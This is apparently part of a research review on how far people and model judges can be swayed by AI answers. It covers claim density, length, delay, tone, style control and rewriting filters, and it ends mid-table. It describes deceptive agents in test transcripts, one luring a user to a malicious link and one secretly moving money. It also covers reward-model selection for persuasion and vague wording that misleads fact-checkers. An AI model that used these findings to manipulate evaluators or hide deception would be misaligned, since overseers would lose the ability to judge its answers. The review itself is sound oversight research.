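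### When a model does the splitting

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people and an AI could do better together than either alone. They collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets, ranging from graduate-level science to transcripts of assistants that might be deceiving someone. On the 952 test questions used for the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right and a majority vote of online participants got 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The best rule for choosing between the two answers based on each side's confidence got 69.3% right.

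The experiment on assistance used the 191 questions on which the model was least confident, and 122 of these formed the test set. One group of 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another group of 59, GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answered them. People in this group had to answer a subtask themselves when the model's stated confidence was below 80%, which happened for about a fifth of the subtasks. GPT-5-mini then assembled the final answer.

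| Condition | Accuracy when the AI alone was right (46 questions) | Accuracy when the AI alone was wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Delegated subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing two candidate answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Xu and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to overreliance, reporting that participants adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time even when it was wrong. Delegation showed no such asymmetry, but it left accuracy about the same or slightly lower, so it can't be said to have protected anyone from bad advice.

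Xu and colleagues suggest that delegation avoided overreliance because participants didn't see the model's answers, but they also describe an interface that displayed the model's answer to every subtask. Participants also saw the whole question, so they were not low-bandwidth overseers, and the model synthesized the final answer, mostly from its own work. On the reading test QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used, delegation raised majority-vote accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5%. But people had to answer only 0.5% of those subtasks, and the model alone also scored 62.5%.

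Delegation helped on questions that divide into separate lookups. On 20 factual search questions, majority-vote accuracy rose from 45% unaided to 55% with delegation, compared with 30% for the model alone. On 12 graduate science questions, where several constraints have to fit together, it fell from 50% to 8%. On the 17 deception transcripts, unaided majorities judged 9 correctly, the model alone 14, and majorities with delegation none. These samples are small, but the deception result is hard to attribute to chance.

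Splitting the task caused this failure. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the task into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorized account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. None of the subtasks covered whether the agent was behaving suspiciously, and the model answered all 14 confidently, so it referred none to a person. Xu and colleagues propose instructing the model to ask, section by section, whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the full conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, which would remove the limit on what each person sees.

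## How much persuasion depends on length, speed and factual content

Splitting a task keeps each person's reading short, but people need an overview of the whole task to judge many answers. A blunter restriction lets the evaluator see the whole question but shortens the AI's reply. Whether this helps depends on how people respond to shorter replies. The largest experiments on this vary what an AI may write and measure how much a conversation with it changes people's political opinions or belief in conspiracy theories.

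### Matching an AI to a debater's pace

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a partner who argued for the stance, and rated it again. They did not know whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Relative to that group, the AI raised agreement by an average of 13.9 points across the first two studies. The 56 debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, raised it by 8.3 points.

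The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To find out whether this explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues ran 1,396 conversations in which the AI had to match the debaters on both counts. Their software held each reply back for about 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because models told to write about 51 words followed the instruction only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the target every day, using

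ℓ = (E − pM)/(1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 61 words by the halfway point, its prompt would ask for 41 from then on. The replies ended up averaging 55 words, though individual ones could run longer.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay | Claims per conversation | Effect on opinion |
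|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 294 | under 1 second | about 37 | about 13.9 points |
| AI, shortened and slowed | 55 | 92 seconds | about 12 | about 9.7 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | about 4.6 | 9.7 points |

The coached debaters were 43 members of the original group who returned after spending eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The table's figure for their claims is calculated from the reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%.

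Shortening and slowing the AI's replies reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5), or about 30%, making it about as persuasive as the coached debaters. That is a large reduction, but the AI kept about 70% of its effect with less than a fifth of the words per reply. It was still about twice as persuasive as ordinary online workers, who moved people by 4.7 points.

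The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't show how much of the loss came from each. This is a serious gap for anyone designing a restriction, because a delay has almost no downside. The evaluator loses time but still gets the whole answer. If the delay caused most of the loss, there would be little reason to shorten the answer.

Under the restriction, participants' ratings of how strong their partner's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only six or seven points, and the partner seemed more human to them. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the restriction acted mainly on information. The ratings are consistent with that, but the delays also totalled nearly ten minutes in an average conversation, and participants might well have found the arguments weaker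 because they had more time to think.

### Counting claims

Their preferred explanation is claim density, which, despite its name, is the total number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The idea comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead researcher that involved 76,977 UK adults and 19 models. Each model received one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to supply facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

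GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers then counted the claims in about 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, with an average correlation of 0.76, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. The correlation is very uncertain (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99) because there were only eight instructions to compare. Across all randomized conditions, including different models and training methods, claim density explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. In the 2026 experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues put claims and words into the same statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion.

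The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. In the *Levers* study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to supply facts, and 62% of them were accurate. Under other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Another model, told to fabricate information, made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making many claims and to add little to persuasion themselves.

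People in the 2026 experiments could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Participants' sense that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

*Levers* also includes a small optimization experiment, which is the part of the paper closest to training on human approval. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, a language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model picked one. With two open-weight Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points, added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. At 0.30 points per claim,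 the extra claims account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model must also have selected for something else that persuades people, so a limit on the number of claims would probably have left most of the gain.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, took the opposite approach, starting with a conversation known to change minds and removing one feature at a time. US adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A model condensed this into a statement, and participants rated their confidence in the statement from 0 to 100 before and after an AI argued against it. The first study used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

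| Condition | Participants | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | |
| Standard conversation | 333 | 10.9 points |
| AI told to be as short as possible | 137 | 13.8 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| AI told to use no facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
| *Second study* | | |
| Standard conversation | 336 | 14.6 |
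| One message, no conversation | 364 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 203 | 1.4 |

Telling the AI to be brief cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588, yet belief fell slightly more than in the standard version. After adjusting for starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimated that the brief version reduced belief by 2.7 points more than the standard one, with a 95% credible interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more.

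Length may still matter. With groups of this size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect. The same limit applies to the first study's other null results, including the one for warning participants. These results make a very large loss unlikely, but the study could easily have missed smaller ones.

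The AI also chose what to leave out, under an instruction to be as short as possible "while still being persuasive". In its opening messages it cut back heavily on rapport and common ground, but only slightly on facts and evidence. A model under this kind of limit cuts what contributes least to persuasion. That may suit an evaluator who wants substance, but it also means a word limit removes less of the persuasive material than the number of deleted words suggests.

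Only the ban on facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Under the ban, the AI still told people that their theory was wrong, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For instance, it asked a believer in a 9/11 conspiracy to think of the victims and first responders. The ban reduced the effect by an adjusted 7.2 points (95% credible interval 2.8 to 11.4). Among people who had leaned towards believing their theory, 16.5% ended up leaning against it after the standard conversation, compared with 5.7% under the ban. As Costello and colleagues acknowledge, the ban removed facts, sources, precision and argument all at once, so it is unclear which of these removals weakened the effect.

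Telling AIs to avoid facts, evidence and reasoning also made them less persuasive in two election experiments, where the question had no right answer. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AIs argue for one of two leading candidates to 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates on a 0–100 scale. In Canada, people who talked to the two opposing AIs ended up 10.0 points apart, and the instruction to avoid facts, evidence and reasoning shrank this gap by 5.9 points. In Poland, the gap was 9.9 points and the same instruction shrank it by 7.7. Supporters of the Polish candidate Karol Nawrocki moved 3.3 points towards his opponent after talking to an AI that argued for Nawrocki under this instruction.

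In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on these experiments, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of success out of 27 strategies, although the information presented as fact was not always accurate.

### One message or a conversation

A developer could also limit the model to one message, so that it can't respond to objections. In the second study by Costello and colleagues, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a conversation. The interval runs from 58% to 101%, so the loss could be anywhere from about two fifths of the effect to nothing.

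*Levers* found a clearer advantage for conversation. According to the journal version, a static 200-word message moved opinions by 6.1 points with GPT-4o, and conversation added 2.9 points. With GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6 points. The static messages therefore achieved about two thirds of the full effect, well within the range that Costello and colleagues give. But the conversations averaged seven turns and probably contained far more text than the static message, so some of the difference may come from the amount of text rather than the interaction. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages on controversial US issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

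On this evidence, limiting the number of turns might remove a fifth to a third of an AI's persuasive effect. It also prevents the evaluator from asking questions, which may help an AI that is hiding something.

### Why one length cut mattered and the other didn't

Cutting length seems to have reduced an AI's persuasive effect by 30% in one experiment and not at all in another, but the two cuts were very different in size. The word totals in the first row below are the average reply length multiplied by the average number of turns.

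| Restriction | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to debaters' length and speed | about 1,900 → 350 (−82%) | 37 → 12 (−68%) | 1.9 → 3.4 |
| Told to be as short as possible | 1,226 → 588 (−52%) | 26.2 → 17.7 (−32%) | 2.1 → 3.0 |

The number of claims fell by about two thirds in one case and one third in the other, but in both the shorter text contained more claims per word. If claims matter more than words, shortening the AI's responses in the conspiracy study removed little of what was persuading people.

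A rough calculation makes the comparison more precise. Hackenburg and colleagues relate persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each halving of that number should reduce persuasion by about the same amount. Going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings. If the missing claims caused the entire loss of 4.2 points, each halving reduced persuasion by 2.6 points. Going from 26.2 claims to 17.7 is a little over half a halving, so it should reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points, which is at the edge of the interval that Costello and colleagues report. Detecting a loss that small would have required roughly twenty times as many participants.

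The two scales measure different things, and the two teams counted claims differently, so this shows only that the results can be reconciled. A straight-line relationship fits the results less well, because at 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have produced a drop of 7.5 points, nearly twice the actual drop. Most of the persuasive effect seems to come from the first dozen claims, in which case a length limit has to be drastic to make much difference.

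The number of claims may not be the whole explanation. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the restricted AI with fewer than half as many claims. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have beaten them. When the analysis included the restricted AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at equal numbers of claims, though this could be chance (p = 0.07). Confident wording doesn't seem to explain the AI's advantage over people, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than they did.

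The kind of claim probably matters too. Under the ban on facts, the AI in the conspiracy study still made about seven claims per conversation, but fewer than one was specific and factual. The same halving rule predicts a loss of 4.9 points, and the observed loss was 7.2. The uncertainty covers both numbers, but a larger loss than predicted is what one would expect if specific evidence persuades more than general remarks.

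Delay is the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss, because it fits both experiments. Costello and colleagues shortened the AI's text without slowing it down and found no loss of persuasion, while Hackenburg and colleagues shortened and slowed it and did find a loss. Perhaps the long, instant replies had left people too little time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possibility and point out that opinions formed with little thought tend to fade faster. When they contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect, which is some evidence against the idea. The evidence is weak, though, because so little remained of either effect and because the comparison is between AIs and people, not between fast and slow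 AIs.

The tasks differed too. Participants in the conspiracy study had written down their reasons before the AI replied, so a short answer could address them directly. Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave may need to hear only that a horizontal rod held it out. A general policy question, such as whether to raise a tax, rarely has one decisive fact, so making more points gives a persuader more chances to raise one the listener cares about. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among several explanations that they can't distinguish with their data. Another is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

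These explanations have different consequences for design. A limit of three claims would help if people respond to the number of arguments, even if the model chose its best three. But if people respond to the one argument that fits them, a model that has enough information about its evaluator could stay within the limit and lose very little persuasive power. An experiment that varied length, delay and the number of claims separately could largely determine which explanation is right.

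### The evidence that persuades is the evidence an evaluator needs

In the conspiracy study, the AI was usually arguing against a false belief. Banning facts and reasoning made it about a third as effective, so more people kept a belief that the evidence contradicts. The fall in persuasion alone is therefore not enough to call the ban a success. Readers need specific, relevant evidence to recognize a good argument, and the ban stops honest models as well as dishonest ones from providing it.

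Suppose an evaluator sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and would accept half of each without any argument. A full argument raises acceptance by 14 percentage points whether the answer is right or wrong, and a short one raises it by ten. With full arguments, the evaluator accepts 64 right answers and rejects 36 wrong ones, for a total of 100 correct verdicts. With short arguments, the evaluator accepts 60 right answers and rejects 40 wrong ones, which is also 100 correct verdicts. Limiting length prevents four false acceptances but causes four false rejections. That may be worthwhile if false acceptances do much more harm, but it doesn't make the evaluator better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

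A length limit improves judgment only if it weakens arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. This is hard to count on because participants noticed almost none of the false claims. A limit might still help, though, because accuracy fell when models produced more claims. At 25 claims, GPT-4o made roughly 15 accurate claims and ten inaccurate ones, compared with about eight and two at ten claims. Going from 25 claims to ten would therefore remove about half of the accurate claims and nearly four fifths of the inaccurate ones. However, these figures come from different instructions, and a model forced to drop claims might not drop the false ones first.

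Short answers also leave evaluators more time to check each claim, which is probably the best argument for them. An evaluator with three minutes and 37 claims has about five seconds for each. With 12 claims, the evaluator has 15 seconds for each, which might be enough to look up a clause in a lease. The participants in these experiments had no document to consult and little reason to check anything, so the results can't show how much the extra time would help. This argument favours limiting the number of claims over banning facts, because an answer without facts gives the evaluator nothing to look up.

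A limit on the number of claims can allow a misleading answer while cutting an honest one short. In the lease example, one accurate claim about clause 9 was enough to mislead, and correcting the false impression takes a second claim, which a tight enough limit would exclude.

### From changed opinions to grades

These experiments are indirect evidence about people who grade AI answers, because they measure average movement on an opinion scale. A policy stance, such as support for a new tax, has no answer key, so nobody can count how many wrong answers the participants accepted. A shift of 14 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed sides, and it can't be converted into a false acceptance rate.

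Evaluators also have a different task from survey participants. Those in the study by Wen and colleagues had the passage in front of them and had to find the right answer, which should make them harder to persuade than someone chatting about politics. But survey participants usually arrive with an opinion, while an evaluator comparing two answers about an unfamiliar contract may have none, which could make the evaluator easier to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 for the better informed). If less knowledgeable evaluators respond in the same way, the volume of information will influence them most when they are least able to judge it.

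Telling evaluators to expect persuasion may not protect them. In the conspiracy study, participants who knew the AI would try to change their minds still moved by 9.1 points. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants in the Canadian and Polish experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and those experiments still found large effects.

These effects fade, but this is less reassuring for grading than for politics, because a voter has months to reconsider, while a rating enters the training data as soon as the evaluator submits it. Persuasion also affects what people do, not only the opinions they report. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants received a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to Save the Children, and an AI raised more money from them than professional fundraisers did. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they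 could no longer detect any effect, but the first donations had already been made.

Training would probably also win back some of the 4.2 points that the AI in the throughput test lost under the word limit. That AI had instructions to persuade and a word target, but it had not been trained to persuade people in 55 words, so the 9.7 points that remained are what an untrained persuader achieved. A policy trained on evaluators' approval under the same limit would learn which 55 words work best. In *Levers*, the reward model improved persuasion just by choosing among a dozen replies.

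## Removing tone, formatting and confident wording

Limiting an answer's length or number of claims removes evidence along with persuasion. A rule against style is meant to keep the evidence and remove only the presentation, such as headings, praise, enthusiasm and confident wording. The rule is useful if presentation by itself makes evaluators more likely to approve an answer, and if it can be removed without changing what the answer claims.

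### What human voters reward

Most of the evidence about people comes from websites where users compare two anonymous answers and vote. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, runs one called Showdown. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Voters also favoured richer formatting and slower answers. Scale AI suspects that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought. If so, delaying an AI's replies as a defence may have a drawback, because a slow answer might seem more trustworthy than a fast one.

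Tone affects votes too. *Sentiment Control*, from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), used a model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. They lost to very negative answers 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

None of these votes controls for substance, since a longer or more cheerful answer may also be a better one. The evidence on flattery is stronger. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 people. Participants preferred and trusted assistants that validated them, although the validation made them surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. But validation is only partly style. An editor can delete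 "great question" without loss, but "you were right to walk out" is a judgment, so deleting it changes the advice.

Confident wording is harder to assess because neither site's regression has a variable for assertiveness or missing hedges. The votes therefore can't show whether voters prefer "the notice period is sixty days" to "the notice period appears to be sixty days". In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI outperformed human debaters despite using fewer emphatic words, which is mild evidence that emphasis didn't cause its lead.

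### What model judges reward

Experiments on model judges can control substance more strictly. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. They asked seven models to choose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges chose correctly more often if the right answer was also in English, so they were partly choosing the language. Familiarity explains only part of this. Judges tended to prefer text they found less surprising, but the correlation between surprise and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and a preference for English remained when texts were equally predictable.

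Length also affects model judges. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cite work in which reward models that grade reasoning one step at a time gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, so a high score from one may be a poor sign of the qualities developers want.

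### Correcting the score

One remedy leaves the answers as they are and adjusts the ranking afterwards. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this for Chatbot Arena, which the LMSYS research group ran at the time. The usual regression gives each model a strength β and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds terms for presentation:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

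The four z terms compare the answers' length, lists, headers and bold text, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give that feature. For a feature f,

z = normalize((f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)).

Dividing by the sum of the two lengths expresses the difference in length as a proportion of the total. Before normalization, a 20-token difference becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

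LMSYS estimated the coefficient γ at 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. In an even contest, one unit of extra length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, and one unit of extra lists raises it to less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Much of evaluators' apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for long answers, which tend to contain more lists.

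Suppose two models are equally good, but in one contest A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200. The proportional difference is 400/800 = 0.5. If normalization turns this into 2, length adds 2 × 0.249 = 0.498 to A's log-odds of winning, and A should win 62% of such contests. A regression without style terms would rate A about 87 Elo points above B. Style control attributes the same wins to length and rates the models as equal. This works only because the length of each model's answers varies between contests. If these were the only two models and A always wrote three times as much as B, the regression could not separate the effect of A's length from that of its quality.

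The adjustment changed both leaderboards considerably. The ranks below use all of each site's style variables together, which for Showdown include loading time.

| Leaderboard | Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Showdown, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
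| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |
| | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 |

A model's rank can depend heavily on which variables the ranking controls for. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, and controlling for markdown alone moved it from ninth to fifth on Showdown. With all the controls applied, it was ninth again.

Any feature left out of the regression still counts toward a model's measured quality. When Arena added emoji and tone to its variables, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. The site's operators described that version of Maverick as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

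Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS points out that explaining the reasoning may make an answer both longer and better. In the lease example, mentioning that the landlord can waive the notice period makes the honest answer longer and more useful, but style control would discount some of the votes the answer gains from that addition.

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to a regression without style control by default, because style affected votes differently there. This implies that style control was the default elsewhere. In May 2026 Arena began correcting for two more biases, which it had found in votes on comparisons it had made from ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came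 from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

Style control corrects an average over many votes, so it doesn't stop an individual voter from approving a wrong answer because it is long and cheerful. A developer could subtract the style terms from a reward model's score, which would reduce the incentive to pad answers during training, but this wouldn't help a user decide whether to act on a particular answer.

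### Rewriting every answer

Before evaluators read the answers, a separate model rewrites all of them in the same plain prose, without headings, emoji, compliments or the original model's verbal habits.

The closest test used model judges and put the answers into a common style that was not plain. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate a panel of other models gave them. Llama-3.1-8B favoured itself by 18.7 points and the larger Llama-3.1-70B by 3.3. After another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both sides' answers in an "attractive" style, the bias fell to 7.2 and 1.4 points.

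Restyling thus removed roughly three fifths of the self-preference. The figures for the larger model are less certain, because a change of 1.9 points on 500 prompts is only about ten verdicts, and the panel agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample. Since a deliberately attractive style helped, making the answers alike may matter more than making them dull. The remaining bias could come from traces of style that the rewriter missed or from content. A judge probably accepts some of the errors in its own answers because it makes the same errors when judging, and rewording doesn't correct them.

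Rewriting can also alter what it should preserve. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which AI editing changed writers' intended meaning even when it was told to correct only grammar. In another, rewriting by models reduced variation in text complexity by 21–50%. A style filter is meant to make texts more uniform, but this may remove useful warnings. In the study by Wen and colleagues, self-contradictions gave away wrong answers, and a rewriter that smoothed them over would make those answers harder for evaluators to detect.

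Removing hedges causes a similar problem. The "probably" in "probably sixty days" gives the evaluator a reason to check the lease, so a rewriter that deletes it changes the claim. Training a model for tone can also introduce errors that a rewriter won't fix by removing the tone. Wu and colleagues report that when researchers trained five models to sound warmer, error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points.

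Someone therefore has to check that the rewriter preserved the meaning. Chen and colleagues tested whether the restyled answers did so, and dropped DeepSeek-V3 from the panel of judges because it had done the rewriting. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding check. The researchers instructed a model to rewrite factual claims in 23 rhetorical styles without changing the facts. An annotator then read 690 of the rewrites alongside the evidence, but not the original claims, and decided whether each was true, false or impossible to determine. The researchers discarded eight styles because at least a fifth of the rewrites in each no longer matched the original verdict. Among rewrites in the other fifteen styles, 90% matched, 8% had become impossible to verify and under 2% had flipped.

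Plain rewriting should do less damage than deliberate rhetoric, but small error rates add up over a long answer. If a rewriter preserved 98% of statements, with independent errors, an answer with twenty statements would be free of errors only about two times in three. Checking every answer against its original would expose the checker to the persuasive text that the rewriter was supposed to remove. Having someone other than the evaluator check a sample limits that exposure but lets some distortions through.

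### Approved vocabularies and banned words

A controlled language permits only approved words and simple sentence patterns. Manufacturers use one such language, Simplified Technical English, in aircraft maintenance manuals. Software can enforce these rules quickly, but it doesn't check whether statements are true, so the misleading answer about clause 9 would pass. If the approved list lacks "waive" or an equivalent, the honest answer can't include its most useful sentence.

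Ban lists instead permit everything except certain words. *Don't Say It!* (2026) compares three ways to impose them, using the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying the most obvious related ones. The three methods are listing the forbidden words in the prompt, blocking them during generation, and suppressing the corresponding concepts inside the model. Blocking is the surest way to keep out particular strings, but it leaves synonyms available. A persuasive model under a word ban would try to get its meaning across without the forbidden words, as a good Taboo player does. Suppressing a concept targets the meaning itself, so it might also stop an honest model from discussing something relevant.

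*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) found that a ban on poetic language partly worked in an AI companion whose instructions also named specific words to avoid. Relative to text length, the companion used those words 9 to 15 times less often than the same system did without the ban. But it still used unlisted sensory words 2.1 to 2.2 times as often as participants did in their own messages, even though the developers had tightened the ban twice during piloting. The study tested one open-weight model and measured its style, not the accuracy of its answers.

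Wang and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens with agreement. They distinguish stock phrases such as "you're right that" from a deeper habit of building arguments for the user's belief and suppressing evidence against it. They argue that simple penalties can fix the phrases but not the habit. This is plausible, but they present no measurements of it in their survey. Wu and colleagues explain that counting phrases wouldn't be enough, because a researcher has to compare what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. A direct test would ban the phrases during training and then count how often the model still endorsed users' errors.

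### Misleading without extra words

The fact-checking study by Leite and colleagues, which first appeared in January 2026, is further evidence that trimming style isn't enough. The researchers validated rewritten claims, then gave them to automated systems that classify claims as true or false. Added length did not predict which rewrites misled the systems. Changing the subject added the most words but almost never got a false claim accepted once the system had the relevant evidence. Vague wording, which barely changed the length, did the most harm. It reversed up to 38% of correct rejections even when the system had the evidence. The systems were fairly small models, so the results may not carry over to people or to stronger judges.

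Vague language can look modest and plain, so a filter that removes only emphasis and decoration would let it through. A rule that rewards hedging might encourage it. A plain-style rule should also require an answer to keep its names, dates and quantities. In the lease example, "proper written notice" is calmer and shorter than "sixty days' written notice", but it leaves out the number of days, which decides the case.

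## Showing the answer without the explanation

Removing decoration from an answer leaves its argument in place, and in the lease example two plain, true sentences about clause 9 were enough to mislead. Showing only "yes" or "no" removes the argument too, but it also removes any reasons that might have helped the evaluator confirm a right answer or detect a wrong one.

Whether people judge better this way depends on two rates. Suppose a question has two possible answers and an AI picks the right one with probability a. People follow a share R of its right answers and a share W of its wrong ones, so W is the false acceptance rate. Their own accuracy is then

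aR + (1 − a)(1 − W),

and adding an explanation changes it by

a × (change in R) − (1 − a) × (change in W).

If the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people follow both right and wrong answers five percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, even though they are no better at spotting errors and accept more of them. If the AI were right only 30% of the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy by two points. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of exploitability, and an experiment has to measure separately how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones.

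### Advice from an AI that is usually right

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, compared AI answers shown with and without explanations. Their 320 online participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a worker earned more than a set amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral explanation, a persuasive one, or one that GPT-4o was told to write as propaganda with logical fallacies. One propaganda explanation described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

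Marusich and colleagues expected persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ detectably between the four conditions (p = 0.44). Reliance on the AI did differ (p = 0.03). People followed it more often with a neutral explanation than with a bare prediction, and perhaps also with the mildly persuasive explanation (p just under 0.09). The propaganda raised reliance less, possibly because people found it unconvincing.

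An exploratory analysis separated right predictions from wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw only the prediction, and 31% were with the neutral explanation, compared with 23% and 24% with the two persuasive versions. These differences could be due to chance. Equal rises in reliance should still have improved accuracy slightly, as in the calculation above, but groups of 80 people are probably too small to detect a gain of a point or two.

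Another experiment did find a gain. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. All of them saw advice from GPT-5.1 that was right on 75% of the listings, and half also saw its explanation.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
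| No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 62.4% |
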